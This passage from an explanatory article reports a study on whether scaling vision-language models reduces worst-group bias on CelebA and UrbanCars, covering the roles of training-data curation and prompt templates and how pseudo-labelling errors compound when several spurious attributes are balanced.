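Choosing a better model might make all these corrections unnecessary. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, zero-shot on datasets including ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. The task in UrbanCars is to tell urban cars from country cars in composite pictures with two spurious attributes, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow.

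The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the models. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often have more training data and newer designs, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model was better on ImageNet 25 times, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA it was better only 10 times, and the average change was −0.6 points. The correlation of 0.48 on CelebA therefore probably reflects what large models have in common besides their size.

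On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. The average change was −4.2 points, but a few large drops strongly affect that average. In one version of SigLIP 2, for example, accuracy on the worst group fell from 82.4% to 34.4% between the base and the large model. The results show that larger models don't reliably improve worst-group accuracy, but not that they generally reduce it.

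Prompt wording also affects these results. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the tests with 80 templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The correlation for data size was 0.49, so data size was still the better predictor.

The quality of the training data also seems to matter. Models trained on DFN-5B, which a filtering network selected from web data, averaged 86.2% worst-group accuracy on CelebA without tuning, compared with 70.6% for models trained on OpenAI's original data. A version of SigLIP did best on both bias tests, with 89.2% on CelebA and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Its CelebA result is slightly above the 88.4% that DPT reached by tuning the older ViT-L/14.

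Sarridis and colleagues compare two datasets of about 2 billion images each and attribute a 25-point difference on UrbanCars to curation alone. But the averages for the two datasets come from different sets of models. The study also includes a filtered and an unfiltered dataset from the same source, with about a billion images each. Models trained on the filtered data average 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 52.7% for those trained on the unfiltered data, but both groups average 62.0% on UrbanCars.

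A model that does well zero-shot can still fail after training on skewed data. Zaazou and Thomas tested this with pictures of people, using a training set in which 95% of the women were in kitchens and 95% of the men were in construction settings. At recognising gender, SigLIP 2 had a worst-group accuracy of 64.2% zero-shot and 32.3% with an ordinary linear probe on the same embeddings. The figures for CLIP, the older model, were 48.3% and 23.4%, so worst-group accuracy was roughly halved in both.

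### Several attributes at once

UrbanCars has eight groups, because each of its two attributes doubles the number.

Sarridis and colleagues found that model size helped less as more attributes conflicted with the label. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both attributes matched the car and 0.16 when neither did. The correlation between data size and accuracy barely changed, at 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models may be better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the label.

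With pseudo-labelling, each extra attribute makes the rarest groups smaller and less pure. Suppose a class has 5,000 training images, each attribute matches the label in 95% of them, and CLIP labels each attribute wrongly in 5% of cases. For simplicity, assume the matches and errors are all independent.

| Attributes | Images that break every pairing | Images CLIP puts in that group | Share that belong there |
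|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 475 | 50% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 45 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4 | 12.5% |

With two attributes, balancing the class's four groups would give the 45 images a quarter of the class's weight. Each would count about 91 times as much as an image from the largest group, even though three-quarters of the 45 are in their group by mistake. With three attributes, the training set may contain no genuine examples.

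Labelling fewer attributes keeps the groups larger but leaves some shortcuts in place. If a developer names only the background in UrbanCars and balances the groups by it, a cow next to the car still predicts "country" as well as before, and the model may rely on the cow more after the correction. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which introduced UrbanCars, warns that mitigating one shortcut can amplify others.
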